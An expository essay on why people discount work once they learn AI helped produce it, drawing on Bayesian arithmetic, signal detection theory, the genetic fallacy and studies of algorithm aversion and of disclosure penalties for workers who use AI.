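# Discounting work because AI helped produce it, and what that does to the quality of review

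## When the origin of a piece of work is evidence about its quality

People often rate a piece of work lower, or think less of its author, once they learn that AI helped make it, even when the work is identical. Researchers have looked for this effect in forecasting, office work, fiction, radiology, programming and scientific publishing. The lower rating might be prejudice, or it might be a sensible reaction to a real difference in how often AI-assisted work goes wrong. Either way, marking such work down does not necessarily make a reviewer better at telling good work from bad.

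In an invented case, an editor at a policy institute spends forty minutes reviewing a twelve-page briefing on flood insurance and gives it seven out of ten. Two months later, because of a clerical error, she receives the same briefing again, now with "prepared with AI assistance" on the cover. She does not recognize it. This time she spends ninety minutes on it, gives it five, remarks that the author seems to have made little effort, and finds a wrong total in a table that she missed the first time.

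The *provenance* of a piece of work is how it was made and who or what made it, as opposed to what it contains. The line on the cover is a *provenance label*, a statement to the reviewer that the work was made by a person, by a person with AI help, or by AI. Work is *AI-assisted* if a person made it with AI help, and *AI-generated* if AI did most of the making.

In the story, the label changed the mark, the editor's opinion of the author, the time she spent checking and the number of errors she caught. The two-point drop for identical work is a *provenance discount*. If the author disclosed the AI use, the resulting loss of trust, perceived competence or marks is a *disclosure penalty*. Labels can also have the opposite effect. Research on advice uses *algorithm aversion* for preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better, and *algorithm appreciation* for giving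 advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. The only clear gain from the label was that the editor found the wrong total, and she could easily have given the lower mark without finding it.

Whether an AI label appears to matter depends a good deal on which outcome researchers measure. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, as AI-written, or with no author line. The labels did not systematically change the average ratings, but they did change how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy and had only limited effects beyond that.

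Ratings have another weakness. Most label studies collect self-reports after participants have finished looking, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such reports cannot show whether a label changes what people see or what they are willing to say. Most of these studies also use only human-made items, however they are labelled. This measures a provenance discount cleanly, but it cannot show whether the discount would be a mistake outside the laboratory, because the experiments contain no AI work whose quality anyone could compare. A label's effect can also depend on what participants believe about the other items. In an earlier experiment with identical human-written Airbnb profiles, an AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

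### What origin is worth before and after a check

Before the editor opens the briefing, its origin is nearly all she has to go on, and if the sources really do differ in quality it would be odd to ignore it. Suppose that 10% of human-made briefings contain a serious defect and 25% of AI-assisted ones do. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a briefing is defective once it has passed a check. In terms of odds:

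odds of a defect after passing = odds before × (chance that defective work passes ÷ chance that sound work passes)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 human-made briefings and 250 of 1,000 AI-assisted briefings are defective, and a check catches 70% of defects and rejects 10% of sound work. The check passes 30 defective and 810 sound human-made briefings, so 3.6% of the human-made briefings that pass are defective. It passes 75 defective and 675 sound AI-assisted briefings, so 10% of those that pass are defective. With a check that catches 99% of defects and rejects 1% of sound work, these shares fall to about 0.1% and 0.3%.

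| | Human-made | AI-assisted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective before any check | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Defective after the 70% check | 3.6% | 10% | 6.4 points |
| Defective after the 99% check | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points |

The odds of a defect start at 1 to 9 for human-made work and 1 to 3 for AI-assisted work. This threefold difference remains after each check, because a check multiplies both odds by the same number (a third for the weak check, a ninety-ninth for the strong one). But after the strong check the odds for AI-assisted work are only about 1 to 300, so an editor who still turned away AI-assisted briefings purely because of their origin would lose about 300 sound ones for every defective one she avoided. After the weak check she would lose nine, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a defective briefing does more harm than losing nine sound ones. Passing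 defective work is a *wrong acceptance*, and turning away sound work is a *wrong rejection*.

Origin can also help her decide where to spend her time. Using the strong check instead of the weak one prevents 29 wrong acceptances per thousand human-made briefings and about 72 per thousand AI-assisted ones. If she has time to give only some of the briefings the strong check, and knows nothing else about them, she should start with the AI-assisted ones. Their origin is a reason to read them more closely, but not to give them a lower mark for the same contents.

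The arithmetic assumes that a check works equally well on both kinds of work, which may be false. Defects in AI-assisted work might be harder to spot because the prose is more fluent. If the strong check caught only 90% of them, 3.3% of the AI-assisted briefings that passed would be defective, roughly ten times the figure above, and the label would then be evidence about how reliable the check was. The 10% and 25% defect rates also have to be estimated, and a rate measured on last year's tools or on other authors' work may be well off for the briefing under review.

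A label is only evidence of origin, and it can be wrong. Moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site associated with the effective altruism movement, asked authors to disclose AI use by hand. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, wrote disclosures they did not need, while some low-effort AI-generated posts opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited them. In July 2026 the moderators began to try automatic labels based on the score from an AI-text detector. Missing labels quickly make labelling less informative. In the invented example, if 400 of the 1,000 AI-assisted briefings carried no label, 200 of the 1,400 unlabelled briefings would be defective, or 14%, and the gap in defect rates between labelled and unlabelled briefings would shrink from 15 percentage points to 11. This assumes that people who omit the label are no more careless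 than people who include it, which seems generous.

### Strictness and discernment

A reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more work, sound and defective alike. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgments on noisy evidence, distinguishes this from real improvement. The theory assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Defective work gives a worse impression on average, but the distributions of impressions for sound and defective work overlap, so some sound pieces look worse than some defective ones. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells sound work from defective work, represented by the distance between the two distributions. The *threshold* is how much evidence of soundness she demands before accepting a piece, whatever her sensitivity.

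Both follow from two proportions: H, the share of defective work that she rejects, and F, the share of sound work that she rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

where d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity and C measures the threshold, with a negative C for a reviewer who leans towards rejection. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a teaching text from the University of Birmingham, works through some imaginary doctors who spot 80% of tumours and raise a false alarm on 20% of healthy X-rays. Their d′ is 1.68 and their C is zero.

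Suppose the editor starts with the same figures, rejecting 80% of bad briefings and 20% of good ones, then resolves to be tougher and catches 90% of the bad ones. If she is no better at telling good briefings from bad, d′ stays at 1.68, so when z(H) rises to 1.28, z(F) rises to −0.40. She now misses half as many bad briefings as before, but she rejects about 34% of the good ones.

Simple accuracy scores hide this. Georgeson's doctors are right 80% of the time, and so is an imaginary machine that finds 98% of tumours and raises false alarms on 38% of healthy plates, yet the machine's d′ is 2.36. The reverse also happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test who score 84% and 74% and have exactly the same d′ of 2.0; the lower scorer is simply readier to say yes. (The formula assumes that the two spreads have the same width. Where they do not, researchers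 often prefer a measure that traces performance across many thresholds.)

Researchers who test reviewers often use *planted faults*, known errors they put into the work to count how many the reviewers catch. If every item contains a planted fault, a reviewer who rejects everything without reading gets a perfect score, so a study needs sound items as well as defective ones.

A provenance label could change an editor's threshold or her sensitivity. If she sees "AI-assisted" and only asks for more before accepting the work, she has raised her threshold. If the label prompts her to check the tables and references, and the defects are there, her sensitivity may go up. It may also go down if she relies on the label instead of reading the work. *Review quality* is how well review separates sound from defective work for the effort it takes, so even a real gain in sensitivity has to be weighed against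 the extra fifty minutes.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an example of a gain in sensitivity. A course on the telltale flaws of AI-generated images raised analysts' sensitivity (d′) by 0.36, and the small shift in their threshold was not statistically significant. However, the analysts were identifying an image's origin, not judging its quality, and their lessons included dozens of examples, which is far more information than a label gives a reviewer.

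*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tests a situation closer to the editor's. The researchers showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 simulated social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the claims were true, and the true and false claims each had equal numbers of human-made and AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels. The others saw labels on AI-generated pictures, but for one of these groups the researchers deliberately mislabelled some pictures.

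People were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels (sensitivity was 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels), though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The average threshold did not detectably change. People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they were also worse at accepting true claims with such pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as reassurance.

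The label in this experiment was, by design, unrelated to whether a claim was true, so relying on it could not help overall. Relying on it would work better in a feed where AI-generated pictures mostly accompany false claims. It would still lead readers to doubt every true claim with an AI-generated picture, a mistake they would avoid by looking into the claim itself.

### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call judging a belief merely by its origin the *genetic fallacy*. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) credits the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel and illustrates it with smoking bans. Nazi Germany's enthusiasm for these bans is no argument against them, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. The genetic fallacy is closely related to the *ad hominem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry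 gives the example of Thompson, whose plan for the wetlands may be very good even though police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence.

Some sources are better than others, so it is not obvious why judging work by its origin should be a fallacy at all. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that reasoning from origins is often fine, and that it works much better for supporting a belief than for rejecting one. A belief is probably true if it came from a process that is nearly always right, such as looking at a nearby cat in daylight. Showing from its origin that a belief is false is harder, because an unreliable process is usually just haphazard. Even a magic eight-ball answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. We can conclude from a belief's origin that it is false only if the process that produced it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that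 it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

AI assistance in the invented example is far from that. Three in four of the AI-assisted briefings are sound, so it would be a bad inference to conclude that a briefing is wrong because AI helped with it, even if nobody had opened the briefing. The figures do show that a given AI-assisted briefing is more likely to be defective than a given human-made one, and so has more need of a check. Klement's argument does not count against that comparison.

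In *The Genetic Fallacy*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from all the evidence now known for and against it. The fallacy is to cite the cause as though it settled the matter when other justifications exist. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that stopped mattering once experiments had established the structure. Where no such evidence exists, Yudkowsky thinks people should pay attention to sources, and he adopts a commenter, Hal Finney's, suggestion to call this legitimate use the "genetic heuristic". He also advises people to be especially suspicious of genetic accusations against beliefs they already dislike, which is relevant to reviewers who dislike AI.

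### How far inspection can replace trust in the source

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the underlying argument more formally. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. Their listener, Arthur, reasonably judges Barry's claim 90% probable and Charles's 10%. But suppose both then present full technical cases that Arthur can follow, equally good and with references that check out. Barry's fame should now have very little effect on how probable Arthur finds each claim. The reverse does not hold. If David's best argument about physics is good and Ernie's is poor, learning that they have the same credentials does nothing to narrow the difference in how probable their claims are.

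The explanation lies in how the pieces of evidence connect. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and when it is running the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night should not change the answer, because in this example the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler *screens off* the night. In the same way, experts' opinions track the truth by way of the arguments for it, so for someone who knows the arguments completely

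P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

A briefing's origin affects its soundness only through its contents. If AI assistance made a briefing worse, it did so by putting something wrong in it, and a reader who took in the contents completely would gain nothing from knowing how they were produced. The editor's inspection is never quite complete. She has the result of a check, which is a noisy report on the contents, and this is why the threefold difference in odds never went away in the worked example. A proof that a computer has verified line by line has been inspected about as completely as anything is. A briefing that rests on interviews can't be inspected nearly as completely, since no amount of reading will show whether the interviews took place.

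Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument can take thirty years of experience the reader lacks. The economist Robin Hanson went further, commenting on the essay that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that what they present is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people who can partly evaluate an argument tend to rely too much on authority anyway, so relying more on the argument is still the better rule of thumb. A much later commenter doubted this, because a single flaw can invalidate an argument and someone who can only partly evaluate it may well miss that flaw.

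For reviewers, I think Hanson's point is mostly right as a description, and it matters most when time is short. An editor with ten minutes per briefing, or a programmer with more incoming reports than anyone could read, is doing something like the 70% check or worse, and at that level origin still makes the difference between 3.6% and 10%. So how much attention a label deserves depends on how good the inspection will be.

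TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), about text from large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), raises a different objection. It argues that the thought behind a text still matters even when readers have the text itself. Most of what people tell one another is hard to verify independently, so readers depend on someone who has put their reputation behind the claim, whom they can question and whose record they can track. On this view, two identical briefings can differ in value if only one has an author who can explain why page six uses the 2019 figures.

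That argument seems correct for claims the editor cannot check, and much weaker for those she can. It is also more about accountability than about AI. A person who verifies an AI-assisted briefing, signs it and answers questions about it has staked their reputation on its claims, though TsviBT would say that someone who had done that much work could have written something better. The essay concedes that its objection weakens the more a person changes the text. AI-assisted and AI-generated work may therefore deserve quite different treatment, and using one label for both omits the information about origin that matters to this argument.

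## Forecasting algorithms that people had seen make mistakes

Forecasting is a convenient place to study how people treat a machine's work, because forecasts by people and machines can eventually be checked against the outcome. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% better than people did, on average. Yet many professionals avoid such formulas, and the researchers suspected that this had a lot to do with having seen a formula make a mistake.

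### Betting on a person or on a formula

In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. Each participant read details from the applications of real former business students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then forecast each student's percentile among their classmates on a measure that combined grades, the respect of fellow students and career success. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same information.

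The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Before any money was at stake, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each, one watched the model make 15, one did both, and one skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more forecasts to make, each worth $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

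The other four studies varied this design. Study 2 showed every participant both forecasters and tested different payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b switched to ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, with a single paid forecast. Study 3b was a larger repeat of 3a, run because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In Study 4, the human alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of the participant's own.

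| Study | What people forecast | Participants | Human alternative | Model's average error | Human's average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Student's percentile | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | Student's percentile | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | State's rank | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | State's rank | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | Student's percentile | 354 | A stranger | 22.0 | 26.6 |

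The model was more accurate than the humans in every study, but it was still not very good on the student task, where it came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer less than a fifth of the time. If students are spread evenly over the percentiles, guessing 50 for every student would give an average error of 25, which is smaller than the participants' average error. The model did much better on the airline task, where its error was about half that of the humans.

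In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In *Algorithm Aversion Review*, Kluver reads the article's chart as showing that roughly 60–70% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 20–40% of those who had. *Reproducing the original findings* shows a smaller gap in its reanalysis of the raw data from the larger airline study. The table also gives participants' average confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

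| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model make smaller errors than the human in the practice rounds. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, though in the smaller airline study the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants money. In the larger airline study, the model's forecasts were worth 49 cents on average and the participants' own were worth 30 cents.

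### Why the model's mistakes counted for more

The explanation Dietvorst and colleagues propose is that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. A driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, yet shrug off having picked the same route themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human forecaster's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies, the one in which the human was a stranger. Some of the leniency may therefore come from people judging their own forecasts.

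This evidence is indirect, because the researchers never told some participants that a mistake was a person's and others that the same mistake was the model's. The lost confidence can also be read more charitably, as a partial correction of excessive optimism. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. People who had watched both forecasters expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, which was far too high but closer to the truth. Although they still expected the model to do much better than they would, 58% bet on themselves, and watching the model had made that mistake more likely.

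One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is often a fair reason to forgive a person's error more readily than a model's, but it wasn't one here, because the airline participants made only one paid forecast and participants in the student task got no feedback during the ten paid rounds.

Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests a different motive for choosing human forecasters over algorithms. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they found that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, and human forecasters are more erratic than algorithms. This does not obviously fit the 2015 results, in which people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

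### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to make people more willing to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They asked 288 laboratory participants to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them in advance that the model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model among those who could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% among those who could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

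People were more likely to accept a model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% accepted a model that they could not alter. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

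In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average than people who could not, mainly because more of them used the model; the adjustments contributed little. In a third experiment, 818 people completed one round of forecasts with the model's help, learned how large their errors had been, and then picked a method for a second round. More than 80% chose to keep using the model in some form. Average errors in the second round were 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10, 18.2 for those who left it alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked their own method, so these four groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had also randomly offered some participants either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited option made smaller errors.

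A supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people offered half of them the model's forecasts and the other half another participant's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the model's from 46% to 69%, and of the other participant's from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing to any fixed forecast, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. The researchers had stated the same average error, 17.5 percentiles, for both sources. More than twice as many people accepted the algorithm's fixed forecasts as accepted the person's, which looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion.

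### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), found a similar preference by giving people identical advice and changing only the provenance label. Participants made an estimate, received the advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

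In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, one pound less than his actual weight. When they revised their guesses, they moved an average of 45% of the way towards the advice if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would change the estimate to 152 with the algorithm's label and 149 with the other label.

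The same thing happened when people forecast songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

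People can favour an algorithm over a person and still give its advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. For accuracy, people should give about 50% weight to one stranger who knows as much as they do, and close to 100% to the combined estimate. Participants gave 24% to the person and 34% to the algorithm, which left them much further below the best weight for the algorithm.

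Experts behaved differently. The researchers asked 70 professionals in US national security and 301 lay people four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Logg and colleagues report that this made the professionals less accurate than the lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. The evidence that resisting advice was a mistake is weaker than the evidence that the professionals resisted it, because the accuracy comparison rests on three forecasts. For one of them, the advice gave only a 12% chance to something that then happened, so anyone whose own estimate was higher did better by ignoring it.

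### What explains the difference

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Nobody in Logg's experiments had. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen it make mistakes either preferred the algorithm or were roughly evenly split. Logg and colleagues make this point, and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 article as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not claim to find.

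People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg's team reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But a preference for one's own judgment cannot fully explain their reluctance, because people who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger.

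The type of task probably matters as well. Earlier studies found that people trusted their friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In Logg's song and attraction tasks, by contrast, participants forecast a chart position or somebody else's opinion, so the software did not have to predict what the participants themselves would like.

Pooled results from many experiments show a mild aversion to AI overall. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found an average Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations) of −0.21. If responses follow a normal curve, the average response to AI is at about the 42nd percentile of responses to humans. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and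 is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, drew on 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms and also found that customers may be sceptical of them but value their performance.

An average like that can hide effects in opposite directions. Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), conclude that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. They found aversion in other situations, with a d of −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37), which puts the average response to AI at about the 31st percentile of responses to humans.

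Appreciation was also stronger in experiments that showed each participant only one source, and in those that measured attitudes instead of behaviour. The difference between attitudes and behaviour is similar to the result of the larger airline study, where people who had seen both forecasters expressed more confidence in the model but then mostly bet on themselves. The finding about showing only one source fits less well with an experiment by Logg's team, in which 52 people chose directly between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 75% picked the algorithm.

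### From choosing an adviser to judging finished work

These participants had to commit to forecasts they had not seen, and past errors were their best evidence about future errors. The policy editor who reviews a briefing on flood insurance, by contrast, can read it before she decides, and she can reject it and still accept the next one from the same source.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) tested a task closer to reviewing. Participants read finished answers to five economics questions, attributed to either human economists or AI chatbots, and judged whether each was correct. They did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans.

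Antoniou's mathematical model of such judgments separates two reasons for marking AI work down. A reviewer accepts a piece of work if

expected quality, given her impression of the work and its source ≥ her distaste for the source

An editor's estimate of a briefing's quality combines what she already believed about its source with her impression of the work, and the more precise that impression is, the less her earlier belief counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she expects human-made briefings to deserve seven out of ten and AI-assisted ones five, and that she reads one of each and they make the same impression on her. If her impression is as precise as her earlier belief, the gap between her two estimates shrinks from two points to one. If it is nine times as precise, the gap shrinks to 0.2. But if she simply dislikes AI-assisted work and marks it down one point for that, the penalty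 stays at one point however carefully she reads. A discount for AI help therefore probably came from beliefs about quality if it fades as reviewers get better evidence, and from dislike if it persists.

Some of the forecasting results may well apply to her. If she recently caught an AI tool in an embarrassing error, she may hold it against AI-assisted briefings for longer than she would hold an error against a colleague. It is harder for her to judge how much the error should count than it was for Dietvorst's participants, because their model was a fixed formula, whereas an AI tool may have changed a good deal since it made the error. She may also be more willing to accept an AI-assisted draft if she can edit it.

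Neither line of research shows whether a label disclosing AI help would make a reviewer better at telling good work from bad. A person who moves 45% of the way towards every piece of advice from an algorithm, good or bad, scores high on weight on advice without having to tell the two apart. In all of Dietvorst's studies the model was the better choice on average, and in Logg's weight-guessing experiment the advice was almost exactly right, so participants who trusted the algorithm blindly would have done as well as participants with excellent judgment.

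## Workers who say they used AI

The policy editor remarked that the briefing's author seemed to have made little effort. That remark could harm the author for longer than the lower mark, because an opinion of a person also affects how their next briefing is judged and their chances of promotion. Researchers have looked for similar opinions among students, clients, clinicians and managers.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged people who did or did not disclose that they had used generative AI, for example to write a cover letter or grade a test. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports three results from these experiments. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning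 that the professor had graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

A percentage drop in a rating is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts and ignores how much people differ. A later experiment by Schilke and Reimann, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a notice dismissing a coworker. Some participants saw that the managing director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading wheel. All then answered questions about trust, such as whether they would be comfortable giving the director a critical task they could not monitor.

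Average trust was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.03). If the ratings follow a normal curve, the average person who saw the disclosure trusted the director about as much as someone at the 32nd percentile of the group that didn't.

A dismissal notice may be an especially bad place to use AI. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people who use AI for social tasks risk looking lazy and less caring, while using it to write code or organize schedules attracts far less criticism. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* describes a study in which 83% of respondents thought managers were sincere when AI had contributed lightly to their emails, but only 40% did when it had contributed heavily.

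### Disclosing, keeping quiet and being found out

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not AI's involvement was known. The penalty therefore seems to come partly from drawing attention to AI use and partly from revealing it.

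Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running the work through an AI detector, than when the worker disclosed it. A worker who cares only about being trusted is therefore better off keeping quiet as long as nobody finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 16 ÷ 24, or two-thirds. But that chance grows with each piece of work, and at a 5% risk per piece, the chance of being exposed at least once over twenty pieces is 64%.

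Many workers don't disclose that they used AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers have a particular reason not to, because clients' public reviews affect whether they get more work. Researchers also under-report their AI use in scientific papers. Penalizing disclosure thus gives people a reason to leave provenance labels off, and the penalty falls on those who were honest.

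Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, quotes the researchers' finding from the 2025 experiments that people trusted someone who disclosed AI use even less than they trusted an autonomous AI doing the same task. Algorithm aversion alone cannot explain this. If people worried only that AI makes mistakes, adding a person who might catch some of them should not lower their trust.

Students trusted a teacher who graded with AI less than one who used a teaching assistant, so they weren't only objecting to delegation. Schilke and Reimann think part of the problem is that observers can no longer tell what the person's role was.

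### Breaking an unwritten rule

Their wider explanation is that AI use damages *legitimacy*, the perception that someone is behaving properly for their role. People expect a manager who shortlists job applicants to read the applications. If she says ChatGPT did the shortlisting, she seems to have broken an unstated rule. In the 2026 article, Schilke and Reimann divide legitimacy into three judgments: whether her way of working is typical, whether she is committed to the job, and whether she is authentic, meaning her work reflects her own judgment and values. They propose that people first notice that the method is unusual, then begin to question her commitment and authenticity.

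The researchers described this manager to 130 people to see what people object to, and 76 of them (58%) were concerned about whether her behaviour was appropriate. They said that using ChatGPT was not common practice, that she was taking the easy route, and that using it for a decision about people's lives was insincere. But the questions had practically supplied these themes, since one question defined legitimacy as being "seen as common practice" before asking how the manager fell short of it. The researchers acknowledge that unprompted answers might differ.

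The experiment with the dismissal notice provides somewhat better evidence. Disclosure lowered ratings of the managing director's typicality, commitment and authenticity, and these ratings statistically accounted for the drop in trust. However, the researchers only measured the three judgments and did not vary them independently, so the experiment cannot establish whether the lower ratings or the loss of trust came first. People who disliked the director for any reason might have rated him low on everything. Once the researchers took commitment and authenticity into account, typicality had almost no connection with trust. They interpret this as a sign that typicality affects trust through the other two judgments, but the result would look much the same if typicality mattered little.

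If the account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. But in the 2025 experiments, even frequent AI users had less trust in people who disclosed using it. People who liked AI or thought it accurate reacted less strongly. Perhaps someone can use AI every day and still see it as a shortcut that professionals, or at least other professionals, shouldn't take.

### Lazy, or well equipped

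Schilke and Reimann mostly asked about trust. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, asked what observers infer about a worker's character and ability when the worker uses AI. They ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

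The next experiment suggests that they were right to worry. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. Participants rated the employees helped by AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those in either of the other groups. Across 384 versions of the descriptions, the penalty did not depend on the employee's age, gender or occupation. A general prejudice against people who need help cannot fully explain the penalty, because employees helped by a coworker were rated better than those helped by AI.

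The third experiment gave participants a financial stake in their judgments, unlike asking them to judge an imaginary employee. In it, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, choosing between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it, and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it either. The more managers used AI themselves, the more likely they were to pick a daily user.

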